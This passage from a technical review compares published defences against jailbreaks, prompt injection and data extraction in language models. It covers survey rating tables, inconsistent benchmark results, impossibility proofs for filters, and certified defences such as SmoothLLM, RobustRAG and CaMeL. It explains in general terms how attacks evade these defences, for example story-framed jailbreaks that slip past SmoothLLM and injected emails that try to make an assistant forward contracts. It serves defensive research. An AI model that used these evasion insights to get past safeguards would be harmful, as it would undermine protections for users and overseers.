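Three of the ten attacks, such as planting a hidden trigger in the training data, take place during training. The other seven target a finished model. Jailbreaking, prompt injection and data extraction each have a column, as do less familiar attacks such as membership inference, in which the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data.

Li and Fung, in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, object to listing jailbreaks and prompt injection side by side. They argue that prompt injection is a technique, while jailbreaking is an objective. In their scheme, any manipulation of a finished model through its input is prompt injection, and jailbreaking and stealing the system prompt are goals an attacker may use it to reach, so the same attack can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak.

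The overlap affects how surveyors fill in the table. Suppose an employee types an instruction that overrides the office assistant's system prompt and makes the assistant recite that prompt. A surveyor could enter this test under prompt injection because of its technique, under data extraction because of its result, or under both. In Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal's table, four of the five defences with a tick for jailbreaks also have one for prompt injection.

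In *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking*, Barcha Correia, Achjian and colleagues (2026) build on NIST's taxonomy, which groups attacks by the attacker's goal. They point out that the NIST document classifies jailbreaking inconsistently, as a direct attack by the user on one page and as a form of indirect injection on another.

The objection is weaker if the columns differ in who attacks whom, because users and outsiders call for different defences. The rule that the assistant may email only colleagues hinders an outsider but does not stop an employee from requesting malicious code. The columns still overlap when users inject prompts themselves. A survey could remove this overlap by separating the route (the user's own input or someone else's text) from the aim (forbidden content, an unwanted action or a secret). That would make six columns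 instead of three, with less evidence for each cell.

### Choosing the rows

Nine of Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal's 16 rows concern the three attacks. They fit the six kinds of defence as follows:

| Defence | Matching rows and their ratings | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Data extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input sanitisation | Paraphrasing (moderate), retokenisation (high), SmoothLLM (high), perplexity detection (moderate) | All four | All except SmoothLLM | Perplexity detection |
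| Content filtering | Asking a language model whether the input is compromised (moderate) | – | Yes | – |
| Prompt guidelines | Delimiters, sandwich, instructions to ignore injections (all moderate) | Delimiters | All three | – |
| Response monitoring | Response-based detection (moderate) | – | Yes | – |
| Adversarial training | None | – | – | – |
| Retrieval safeguards | None | – | – | – |

Eleven of the 18 cells are empty. The survey's "fine-tuning" row refers to retraining a model on clean data to remove a hidden trigger, not training it on attacks. No row covers access rights, source vetting or any other control on retrieved documents.

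Broad rows make a table easier to read, but the surveyor has to merge evidence about several defences into one rating. Input sanitisation, for example, contains two defences rated high and two rated moderate. A surveyor could give the whole group the best rating, the worst or something in between, and readers would not know which one was chosen.

Narrow rows have a different problem, because one name can cover different programs. For example, the test software released by Hong and colleagues includes a "perplexity filter" that scores the model's draft answers, but the paper they cite for it describes a filter that scores incoming prompts. A single row for perplexity filters would combine results for both.

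### What ticks and blanks mean

The table has 25 ticks in 160 cells. A blank could mean that the defence cannot work against that attack, that nobody has tried it, or that the survey left it out. Response-based detection has a tick only for prompt injection, but the survey also describes backtranslation and Llama Guard under that heading. Both check for harmful requests or answers, so the blank for jailbreaks is very unlikely to mean that response-based detection has no effect on them.

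The data-extraction column has a single tick, for perplexity detection. The table has no rows for matching answers against known secrets or for restricting access to documents, so the tick doesn't mean that perplexity detection is the only known defence or the best one. The table includes differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that no single record has much effect on the result. The survey describes this as protection for people in the training data, but its data-extraction cell is blank.

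The differential privacy row is also the only one with two ratings. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal rate it high against membership inference, because it prevents that attack by hiding the effect of any one record. They rate it low against gradient leakage, in which an attacker recovers training data from the adjustments calculated during training. The noise needed to prevent this can badly damage the model.

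A single rating for the row would have been wrong for one of the two attacks, and other rows may have the same problem. Perplexity detection is rated "moderate" against jailbreaks, prompt injection and data extraction, although only some of these attacks use the gibberish that the method detects. A data extraction attack, for example, can ask for someone's telephone number in an ordinary sentence.

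### Ratings that come from arguments

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal rate retokenisation high because, they argue, splitting text into different tokens fundamentally changes how the model interprets it, which makes it harder for attackers to predict how the model will process their input. They rate SmoothLLM high because it makes the model more resilient and limits attackers' ability to jailbreak it, a reason that nearly restates the rating. They rate delimiters only moderate because the model still interprets the text between them.

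These are arguments about mechanisms. The survey sets no threshold, such as a maximum attack success rate, that a defence must meet to be rated high. Its conclusion comes closest to a definition, calling a defence highly effective if developers can make it as sophisticated as it needs to be to counter the attacker. By this definition, a rating predicts how a contest between attackers and defenders would go. For example, the survey rates anomaly detection high against poisoned training data because attackers might struggle to evade a sufficiently advanced version.

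Such arguments can be useful. The one about delimiters identifies a real weakness and applies to attacks that nobody has tested yet. But the standard is not the same for every row. Several defences are rated moderate because a clever attacker might find a way around them, and the same is true of retokenisation and SmoothLLM. An email that asks the assistant in plain English to forward a contract does not depend on exact tokens, so there is little reason to expect retokenisation to stop it.

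Changing the tokens may even help an attacker. Li and Fung describe a jailbreak that searches for an unusual way to split a request into tokens, so that the model still understands the request but no longer refuses it. They note that converting all text back to its standard tokens stops this attack. Retokenisation as a defence does the opposite, deliberately moving text away from its standard tokens. One of the models Jain and colleagues tested also refused less after retokenisation. The argument for the high rating is based only on how retokenisation affects the attack, and leaves out how it affects the model's refusals.

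### Tables of reported results

A survey can copy the results each study reports instead of guessing how effective each defence is. Barcha Correia and colleagues found 217 works by searching Scopus, a database of academic publications, and added the papers on defences that NIST cites, for a total of 250. They kept the 71 that proposed, built and tested a defence for text models, then added 17 more that met the same criteria. Their catalogue of these 88 studies lists each defence's results and the model and attacks used to test it. It also records whether the defence needs access to the model's internals and whether its code is public.

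Keeping the details shows how hard the results are to compare. Three of the studies tested a version of Llama 2 on the same collection of harmful requests, used the same attack program and reported attack success rates. But they used different parts of the collection, different variants of the model and different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Their success rates without a defence also differed. If one study starts from 80% and another from 40%, a final rate of 10% is a larger reduction in the first.

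The catalogue also has no column for loss of quality, because many of the studies did not measure it. Barcha Correia and colleagues recommend that future studies report false positives, added computation, and whether people or a program judged the answers.

They also advise that studies need not report the share of attacks that a defence misses, because it equals the attack success rate. The two are equal only if every missed attack succeeds. Suppose a filter catches 70 of 100 jailbreaks and the model refuses 24 of the other 30. The filter has missed 30%, but the attack success rate is 6%. A miss rate from a test of a filter is therefore not comparable with an attack success rate from a test of a complete system.

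Geng, Xu and colleagues review 128 studies in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (*Computers, Materials & Continua*, February 2026). Their abstract reports a detection rate of 60 to 80% for input preprocessing and up to 95% protection against known attack patterns for advanced architectural defences. The 95% figure is a best case, whereas the figure for preprocessing is a range of detection rates.

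Later in the review, Geng and colleagues write that input filters detect over 90% of known attacks but less than 40% of new variants. A surveyor could therefore use figures from this one review to rate the same kind of defence high, moderate or low. The review also gives false positive rates of 15 to 30% for these filters. At 15%, an office assistant that receives about 1,000 harmless emails a day would block about 150 of them.

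They also list success rates with and without a defence, taken from separate studies. Four of their seven entries are enough to show the difficulty:

| Defence | Model or test data | Without defence | With defence | Percentage points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Vicuna, an older open model | 98.1% | 0.8% | 97.3 |
| NeMo Guardrails | Anthropic's red-teaming dataset | 7.0% | 1.0% | 6.0 |
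| Spotlighting | GPT-3.5 Turbo, summarising documents | 50.0% | 3.1% | 46.9 |
| Sandwich | GPT-4o, agent tasks | 57.7% | 27.8% | 29.9 |

NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that checks inputs and outputs, ranks second by final rate and last by points removed. Neither ranking is fair, because NeMo Guardrails had at most 7 points to remove and the defences were tested against different attacks. The sandwich was tested against attacks on an agent, and SmoothLLM against jailbreaks of a chatbot. In tests of retrieval systems, the definition of a successful attack also differs between papers.

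Surveys that copy results also lose information about the attacker. The 27.8% attack success rate for the sandwich defence depends on the attack used to test it. Nasr and colleagues report a rate of about 1% when the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence and about 95% when the attacker does.

### One result for one configuration

Hong and colleagues treat a defence's success rate as specific to the test that produced it. They write every result as a configuration ⟨*M*, *A*, *D*, *S*, *J*⟩, for the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of requests and the judge. Each part includes its settings, such as the number of altered copies that SmoothLLM makes. Two results are directly comparable only if all five parts and their settings match. To measure the effect of a defence, a tester changes *D* and keeps everything else the same.

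The evaluation covered 11 models, 20 attacks, nine defences and three judges. Some methods need access to a model's internals, so only 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence were workable, including runs without an attack or a defence. Each combination used the same 100 harmful requests. Half were requests that models often answered without any attack, and half were ones they seldom answered.

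Some low attack success rates were misleading. Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the requests when they were written in plain words, but to an average of only 24.8% across 16 attacks. Many attacks disguise a request, for example as computer code or reversed text, and the model often failed to understand the disguised request. On average, an attack changed the answer from harmful to harmless for 38.9% of the requests and from harmless to harmful for only 8.7%.

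GPT-4.1's average under the same attacks was higher, at 38.9%, so a table of attack success rates would make Ministral-8B look safer. But GPT-4.1 answered only 12% of the plain requests. Against Ministral-8B, plain requests would often work better than the attacks.

A low average can also hide one strong attack. GPT-5.2 gave no harmful answers to the plain requests and averaged 4.7% harmful answers under attack, but one attack reached 41.8%. Another attack uses a second language model to write part of the prompt. Changing only that second model raised the attack's success rate against Qwen3-8B, another small model, from 27% to 61%.

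The choice of judge can even change whether a defence appears to help or harm. RPO, the safety prompt written by a search program, raised the attack success rate by 3.2 percentage points according to the main judge, a language model that was given only the answer. With a second judge, which was also given a description of the harmful request, the rate fell by 0.8 points, too small a change to distinguish from no effect. With a check for refusal phrases, it fell by 2.0 points. A survey could therefore rate RPO as harmful, useless or slightly helpful, depending on which of these results it used.

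Hong and colleagues conclude that researchers should report configurations instead of ranking methods without context. Reporting only the 1,662 separate results would give developers little advice, but some patterns hold across configurations. For example, small open models lost track of disguised requests more often than the large hosted models did, and this held with either of two judges and with any one attack left out. The experiments cover only jailbreaks sent in a single message, so they cannot fill the columns for prompt injection or data extraction. The researchers also have not yet checked the automated judges against people.

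### How one threshold gives different ratings

A surveyor could make the ratings more precise by setting thresholds. Suppose "high" means an attack success rate under 10% with the defence in place, "moderate" means 10 to 30%, and "low" means more than 30%. The first result for SmoothLLM below is the one that Geng and colleagues list, and the other two are from Hong and colleagues:

| Test of SmoothLLM | Without defence | With defence | Rating |
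|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, attack strings | 98.1% | 0.8% | High |
| Six hosted models, 16 attacks | 26.5% | 22.8% | Moderate |
| Five small open models, 20 attacks | 37.9% | 30.5% | Low |

The last result is only just above the threshold, so a limit of 35% would make it moderate. The first result is far from the other two. The first test used only the fragile attack strings that SmoothLLM is designed to break, while most of the attacks in the other two tests rewrite or disguise the request. The studies may also have used different SmoothLLM settings, which a table listing only the defence's name would not show.

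The rating can change even if the model's answers stay exactly the same. In one experiment, Hong and colleagues attacked Qwen3-8B, saved its 100 answers and had them judged in three ways:

- A judge that received the disguised request with each answer counted 83% as harmful.
- A judge that received only the answer counted 27%.
- The first judge, given the original plain request instead of the disguised one, counted 3%.

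Under the thresholds above, the model's built-in resistance to this attack would be rated low, moderate and high. The researchers suggest that the judge may count the attack's own wording as harm when given the disguised request, and may overlook answers to a transformed version of the question when given the plain one.

Grouping defences into broad rows also introduces error. On the six hosted models, an output filter reduced the attack success rate to 2.7%, while JailGuard, which compares the model's responses to altered copies of a prompt, reduced it to 16.5%. Hong and colleagues group both under output detection, with an average of 9.5%. The group would be rated high, although JailGuard alone would be moderate. Another group, backtranslation and SmoothLLM, averages 13.7% and would be rated moderate, although backtranslation alone reduced the rate to 4.6%.

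A defence can also meet a threshold based only on attack success while ruining the application. The output filter that reduced attack success to 2.7% lowered accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points, from 89.2%. It is a deliberately simple filter that looks for listed phrases, so the result does not apply to trained classifiers. Backtranslation and a similarly simple input filter also brought attack success below 10%, but lowered accuracy by 78.5 and 69.0 points respectively.

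If "high" also required a loss of no more than 5 points, none of the five defences tested on the hosted models would qualify, but PrimeGuard would qualify on the small open models. PrimeGuard, which estimates the risk of each request and handles it accordingly, reduced the success rate from 37.9% to 6.9% and lost 4.0 points. However, it lost 11.7 and 9.9 points on two tests of following detailed instructions, so its rating would depend on how the surveyor measures usefulness.

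### What the tables are good for

A table of this kind gives newcomers a good overview of which defences exist and which attacks researchers designed them for. Empty columns can point to neglected problems. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal found no specific defence against model inversion, in which an attacker works backwards from a model's outputs to the data behind them. Barcha Correia and colleagues found little work on preventing the theft of system prompts or on defences designed specifically for indirect injection.

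The company with the office assistant could also use the tables to narrow its search. It could start with the 56 defences in Barcha Correia and colleagues' catalogue that need no access to a model's internals, then look for those with public code. Of the 88 studies, 54 have at least some code available. To choose among the remaining candidates, the company would have to run them on its own assistant, with the same attacks and judge for each, and count how many ordinary emails each one blocks.

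## What theory proves about these defences

A proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, whereas a test covers only the attacks that the testers tried. The value of a proof depends on how well its assumptions describe a real system. Researchers have proved that some kinds of filter can never catch everything they are meant to catch. They have also proved guarantees for a few defences, but each guarantee depends on conditions that an attacker may not keep to.

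### Why filtering by meaning cannot be complete

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that judge a text by its meaning, such as whether it explains how to commit a crime. Its first argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property. A filter that must recognise all malicious code and pass all other code will therefore be wrong about some programs.

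The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover real machines. They argue that judging what a program does is also hard in practice, citing the long struggle to detect computer viruses. The theorem also does not rule out a filter that blocks every program it cannot verify as safe. Such a filter would let no harmful program through, but it would block a lot of harmless code.

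The second argument applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can write its answer in any code the user describes, that the user can decode the result, and that a forbidden text is still forbidden in coded form. The filter has access only to the answer, not to the code. Any harmless answer could then be the coded form of a forbidden one, so a filter that must stop every coded forbidden text has to block everything.

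This proof assumes that a filter must block any answer that could have a hidden meaning. A real filter can instead estimate how likely a hidden meaning is, and nearly all sentences about delivery dates have none. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that the strict result applies only to filters that see the answer alone. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the question as well, so the result does not apply to it.

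A filter that checks each conversation separately cannot stop a user who collects pieces of information across several conversations and assembles them into something harmful, because each piece is harmless on its own. The attack works only if the user already knows how the pieces fit together, which limits the danger. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem, and use access controls and user monitoring alongside filters.

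### Filters that are weaker than the model

A filter normally uses much less computing than the model it guards, since a filter that used as much would double the computing needed for every answer. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this gap can make a filter fail. The proof concerns a filter that reads prompts and must let nearly all harmless ones through. While building the filter, its developers can query the model as often as they like but cannot look inside it.

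The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that someone can set quickly but that take a long, predictable time to solve, even with many computers working at once. Under these assumptions, there are models that no such filter can protect, because some prompts make the model produce harmful answers and the filter doesn't have enough time to tell those prompts from harmless ones.

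Ball and colleagues prove that for any model, there is another of similar speed whose harmful answers no efficient output filter can distinguish from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But the proof also relies on a standard of harm that they choose and the filter cannot consult. They note that output filtering is trivial wherever harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore concerns cases like their example of a business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain clients. It does not affect a program that searches answers for a confidential project name.

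The argument also extends to filters that rewrite prompts, such as paraphrasers. The proof relies on watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in generated text. If a watermark can survive a given set of edits, there are models that a filter limited to those edits cannot protect.

These theorems all show that unprotectable models exist, but not that any model in use is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct for their main theorem may behave in a contrived way. They answer that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. That is a good reason not to trust a filter blindly, but it gives no estimate of how often a particular filter will fail.

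The assumption about computing is realistic, as *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes external filters as working under tight limits on time and computation. The assumption that nobody can look inside the model is easier to avoid. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external guards miss the most informative signal, the model's internal activity, which Anthropic's linear probe already uses. Probes fall outside both sets of impossibility results, but nobody has proved that they catch everything, and Glukhov and colleagues expect such a guarantee to be hard to establish. A company that rents its model usually cannot install a probe, so the theorem applies more closely to that company than to its supplier.

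### Limits specific to prompt injection

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers wrappers that change a prompt before the model reads it. The wrapper must leave safe prompts unchanged and turn similar prompts into similar prompts. A prompt on the border between safe and unsafe has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it, so the wrapper must leave it unchanged too. Under a further condition, a whole region of unsafe prompts remains unsafe after the wrapper is applied.

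Few real defences meet these conditions. The result does not cover blocklists, classifiers that only accept or reject, output filters or human review. Even paraphrasing fits the conditions poorly, because it also rewrites harmless prompts.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) makes an informal argument that is more relevant to the office assistant. The argument is that no fixed policy can reject every false claim that would justify an action and accept every true one, unless the assistant can check them. For example, an attacker's email might say that the supplier's lawyers have changed and that the new firm needs the contract. An assistant that believes such claims will sometimes send the contract to a thief, but one that rejects them all will fail the employee whose supplier really has changed lawyers.

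How often this happens depends on what the assistant can verify. A company with an up-to-date register of its suppliers' lawyers could settle the example quickly. According to the paper, its argument does not show that an uncheckable case will always exist, but such cases are likely to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

### What SmoothLLM's certificate covers

SmoothLLM alters several copies of a prompt at random and takes a vote on the model's answers. Robey and colleagues prove how often the vote will be safe if an attack string is "*k*-unstable", meaning that it works with fewer than *k* changed characters and fails with *k* or more. Let α be the chance that one altered copy gets a safe answer. With ten copies, the vote goes against the defence only if more than half the answers are harmful, so a tie of five to five counts as safe. The chance of a safe result is

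P(safe) = Σ C(10, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(10 − *t*), summed from *t* = 5 to *t* = 10

Here C(10, *t*) is the number of ways to choose which *t* copies get safe answers. Take again the 200-character prompt that ends in a 100-character attack string. The program alters 20 characters in each copy, and α is the chance that at least *k* of them fall in the attack string. Ignoring the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character, the results are:

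| Changes needed to break the attack (*k*) | One copy is safe (α) | The vote of ten is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 88% | 99.96% |
| 10 | 59% | 82% |
| 12 | 24% | 7% |

In the middle row, the chances of exactly five, six, and so on up to ten safe answers are 20.7%, 25.1%, 20.8%, 11.4%, 3.7% and 0.5%, which add up to 82%. The vote magnifies whatever tendency the single copies have, so a fragile attack is almost certain to fail, but a slightly tougher one is more likely to succeed than it would be with a single altered copy.

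*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested real attack strings on two small models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and found no such sharp breaking point. As more characters were changed, the attacks' success rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. For one attack on Llama 2, the fitted curve was 0.292*e*^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013, where *k* is the number of characters changed, so the fitted success rate never drops below 1.3%.

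They therefore replace the assumption with a looser one, that an attack with at least *k* changed characters still works with probability at most ε. This multiplies the lower bound on α by 1 − ε. With ε = 5%, the figure in the first row of the table falls only from 99.96% to about 99.8%, so a few exceptions weaken the guarantee only slightly. But ε is estimated from particular attacks on particular models, and the analysis assumes the attacker does not adapt to the random changes.

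A jailbreak in ordinary language, such as a story, breaks the assumption altogether, because a few typos leave its meaning intact. *k* is then larger than the number of characters the program alters, so α is zero in the formula and the certificate guarantees no protection. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) predicted this in *Breaking the Assumptions* and then tried 100 such jailbreaks on six open models. The average attack success rate was 13.3% without a defence and 15.2% with SmoothLLM.

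Erase-and-Check, another defence with a certificate, has the same weakness. It removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a fixed limit, and runs a filter on every shortened version. If the attack string fits within that limit, one version will be the bare harmful request, so the defence does at least as well as the filter would on that request alone. But if the request is written as a story, removing the ending doesn't leave a bare request. In Pratap and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate was 13.2% whether the defence could erase 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

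### How many poisoned passages RobustRAG tolerates

RobustRAG answers a question from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. Its certificate, presented in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), assumes a limit on how many passages an attacker can plant, but covers attackers who know the whole system and write anything in those passages. Most of the experiments allow one planted passage among ten.

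For multiple-choice questions, the proof counts the passages that support each answer. One planted passage displaces the lowest-ranked genuine passage, leaving nine genuine ones. If six of those support Thursday and three support Friday, the planted passage can raise Friday to four at most, so Thursday wins whatever the planted passage contains. For free text, the software keeps only keywords that appear in enough of the separate answers and has the model answer from those. The certificate is based on the worst answer that could result from any set of keywords the attacker could cause the software to keep.

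Xiang and colleagues measured accuracy on 100 questions from each dataset. With Llama 2 and the keyword method (a plain vote for multiple choice), they obtained:

| Questions | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed with one planted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |

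The defence reduces accuracy only slightly when nobody is attacking, although one combination of model and method lost seven points. The guarantee covers only about a third of the short-answer questions, though the system may well answer others correctly under attack. Responses took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as with ordinary RAG.

The guarantee weakens as the number of planted passages grows, and reaches zero when five of the ten passages are planted. It is therefore more useful for web search, where an attacker will struggle to control half the top results, than for a mailbox, where a stranger can easily send six emails. It also covers only whether answers are correct, so a correct answer could still reveal a salary that the employee should not see.

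### Differential privacy and what it leaves out

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal rate differential privacy high against membership inference, and this is one rating with a theorem behind it. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of training data that differ in a single record, and let *A* be a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outcomes,

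Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one training record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most *e*^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. Suppose ε = 1, δ = 0.00001, and the outcome is a model that reveals Maria's telephone number at least once in a thousand answers. If training without her record gives this outcome a probability of 0.0001, because the model might guess the number, training with her record gives it a probability of at most 2.718 × 0.0001 + 0.00001, or about 0.00028. At ε = 8, the multiplier would be almost 3,000 and the limit about 0.3, which is little protection. A large δ also weakens the guarantee. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit would be just over 0.01, nearly all of it from δ.

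The bound holds for any questions an attacker asks, including ones that adapt to earlier answers, because it limits what the trained model can contain. But it applies to each record separately, and a fact may appear in more than one. If Maria's number is in ten emails and each email counts as a record, the multiplier for all ten can reach *e*^10, or about 22,000.

Differential privacy's guarantee also covers only the training data. System prompts and retrieved documents enter the model's input after training, and the model can copy them out word for word however much noise its developers added during training. Tran and colleagues describe attacks on the document collection itself, including membership inference. A rating of "high" for differential privacy under data extraction would therefore be right for training data but not for the column's other two targets, system prompts and retrieved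 documents.

### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, fits none of the six rows. It limits what a model can do if an injection succeeds. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. One model reads the user's trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads untrusted text but has no tools and can only return values such as a date or an address. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks those labels against security policies written in ordinary code.

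Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to find the delivery date in the supplier's email and put it in the calendar. The plan has three steps: read the email, extract the date, and create the entry. An injected instruction to forward a contract has no effect, because the plan contains no step that sends anything and the model that reads the email cannot add one. If another plan sends a message, a policy can block any recipient whose address came from an untrusted email.

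The injection can still change the date, because CaMeL controls which actions untrusted text can cause and where labelled values may go, but cannot ensure that a value is true. It also treats the user as trusted, so it does not defend against jailbreaks.

Later work has found further gaps. If a plan contains a choice, such as replying only when an email is urgent, the email's content determines which branch runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering. It also reports that the interpreter may still label a value as trusted after an untrusted condition has affected it, and that repeated attempts after a policy refusal can leak information. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to writing the plans in Python, whose flexible rules make it hard to prove where information flows.

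The policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they cannot naturally express a rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed". Nikolaou and colleagues add a checker that examines the whole plan before anything runs and sends it back for repair if it fails. The checker simplifies loops to keep the analysis finite, so it may reject some safe plans.

CaMeL leaves many ordinary tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted injections. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies switched on, about half as many as that paper's own agent. Both results come from researchers with competing designs, and the first used an adapted version of CaMeL's code. Still, some of the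 loss is hard to avoid, because some tasks require information flows that a strict policy forbids. The usual remedy is to ask the user for approval.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a guarantee for a blunter rule. As soon as the agent reads untrusted text, the system permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the theorems. They hold however the model behaves, provided each injection makes a single call at a point fixed in advance. They do not cover cases where a secret the model has read affects whether it follows the injection, or where a tool's reply depends on what the agent sends it. Under this rule, the office assistant could read the supplier's email and tell the employee the delivery date, but could not then reply to the supplier.

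## Tests with fixed sets of attacks

Most published success rates for these defences come from a grid of tests. Researchers pick models and a list of harmful requests, run a fixed set of attacks against each defence, have a judge score the answers, and average the results. This method tests every defence in the same way and needs none of the assumptions that a proof does, but the results depend on which attacks the researchers include.

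### Filling the grid

In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), Chu, Liu and colleagues describe an early large test of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They used 160 forbidden questions, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from companies' usage policies. GPT-4 judged the answers and agreed with human labels on about 95% of a sample of 640. They then tested eight defences: a safety reminder in the prompt, a perplexity filter, Erase-and-Check, a moderation classifier, PromptGuard and three versions of Llama Guard.

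None of the eight defences stopped every attack. PromptGuard cut the success rate to zero for nearly all the attacks that start from well-known jailbreak prompts. For TAP, in which one language model writes and refines the attack on another, it cut the success rate only from 64% to 59% of questions. With all eight defences used together, four attacks still succeeded on 17 to 34% of questions. None of those four starts from a known jailbreak prompt, which probably leaves a filter with less to recognise.

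The averages also include questions that the models answered even without an attack. When asked directly, the eight models gave forbidden answers to 41% of the questions on average, and to 86% of those about political activities. A defence that looks only for jailbreak wording cannot prevent these answers.

### What an average over attacks conceals

Luo and Han's *CASCADE* is a more recent and more tightly controlled grid. It tests defences at three stages: guards on the input, changes to the input and guards on the output. They first ran 19 attacks on six undefended models and kept five effective ones of different kinds. They allowed between 5 and 80 tries per request, depending on the kind of attack, and counted a request as jailbroken if any try succeeded. They ran the main defence tests on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, both old models, because attacks succeed on them more often, which leaves more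 for a defence to prevent.

Trained classifiers did best. WildGuard, a moderation model, reduced attack success by 80% on average when it read the input and by 71% when it read the output. Llama Guard on the output achieved 67%. The perplexity filter managed 19%, and four kinds of safety prompt between 2% and 18%. The results for single attacks look very different from these averages. On Vicuna, the attacks jailbroke the following percentages of 100 requests:

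| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | PromptGuard | WildGuard on input | Llama Guard on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template with an attack string | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Attack string alone | 93 | 1 | 60 | 3 | 13 |
| Template restricting the answer's style | 94 | 94 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Fixed disguise | 100 | 100 | 57 | 23 | 97 |
| Disguise written by a model | 91 | 94 | 94 | 60 | 39 |

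The perplexity filter stops the second attack almost completely and does nothing against the other four, so its average of 19% is not close to its result on any of them. That average could fall anywhere from near zero to near 99%, depending on how many attacks in the list resemble the second. The first attack also contains an odd string, but the filter probably misses it because it averages over the whole text, and a long template of ordinary prose surrounds the string.

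Luo and Han labelled samples of answers by hand and found that their judge model had classified 82% of those from undefended systems correctly, and 90% of those from defended ones. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 97% from one of 6%, but not a rate of 4% from one of 6%.

### Why studies disagree about the same defence

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) got much better results from a safety prompt. They attacked seven open models with 250 prompts each, then tried four defences on two of the models. The safety prompt was a reminder to refuse harmful requests whatever their framing. With it, the attack success rate on Mistral-7B fell from 50% to 10%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rate dropped from 45% to 5%.

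Each of these rates comes from 20 prompts. The 10% is two successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. Paraphrasing also lowered Llama's rate to 5%, but on Mistral it raised successes from ten to twelve, which may be chance. The study's "perplexity filter" changed nothing on either model, but it scores features such as special characters and mixed alphabets instead of computing perplexity.

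A short program judged these tests by looking for stock refusal phrases, but it recognised only those typed with a straight apostrophe. In the main experiment it therefore counted at least 80 refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks, 49 of them from Llama-3.1-8B. It put the attack success rate at 40.8% for that model and 16.8% for its predecessor. When a language model judged the same experiment, the rates were 18.4% and 17.2%. Niloy and Rahaman scored the defences only with the faulty program and call those results provisional. A reminder could appear to work under such a program merely by changing how the model words its refusals.

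Other studies found a smaller benefit. A similar reminder lowered the success rates of 16 attacks in Chu and colleagues' grid by only two to nine percentage points, and Luo and Han's average reduction was 18%. The number of tries explains part of the difference. Niloy and Rahaman sent each prompt once. In Luo and Han's tests of the fixed disguise on Vicuna, the reminder cut success from 52% to 31% when the attacker tried each of three versions once. Over 36 tries, it cut the share of jailbroken requests only from 100% to 96%. A safety prompt may therefore barely delay an attacker who keeps trying, even if it discourages one who tries only once.

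Results also disagree because studies use the same name for different defences. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, compared five defences on six open models with one to four billion parameters, using 74 prompts for each pairing of defence and model. Input filtering did worst, with about 42% of attacks succeeding on the larger of two Llama models. Checking the finished answer did best, and stopped every attack on two of the six models. In Luo and Han's tests, however, the best single defence was an input filter. Their filter, WildGuard, is a trained classifier, whereas the one Jaiswal and colleagues tested matched keywords and patterns.

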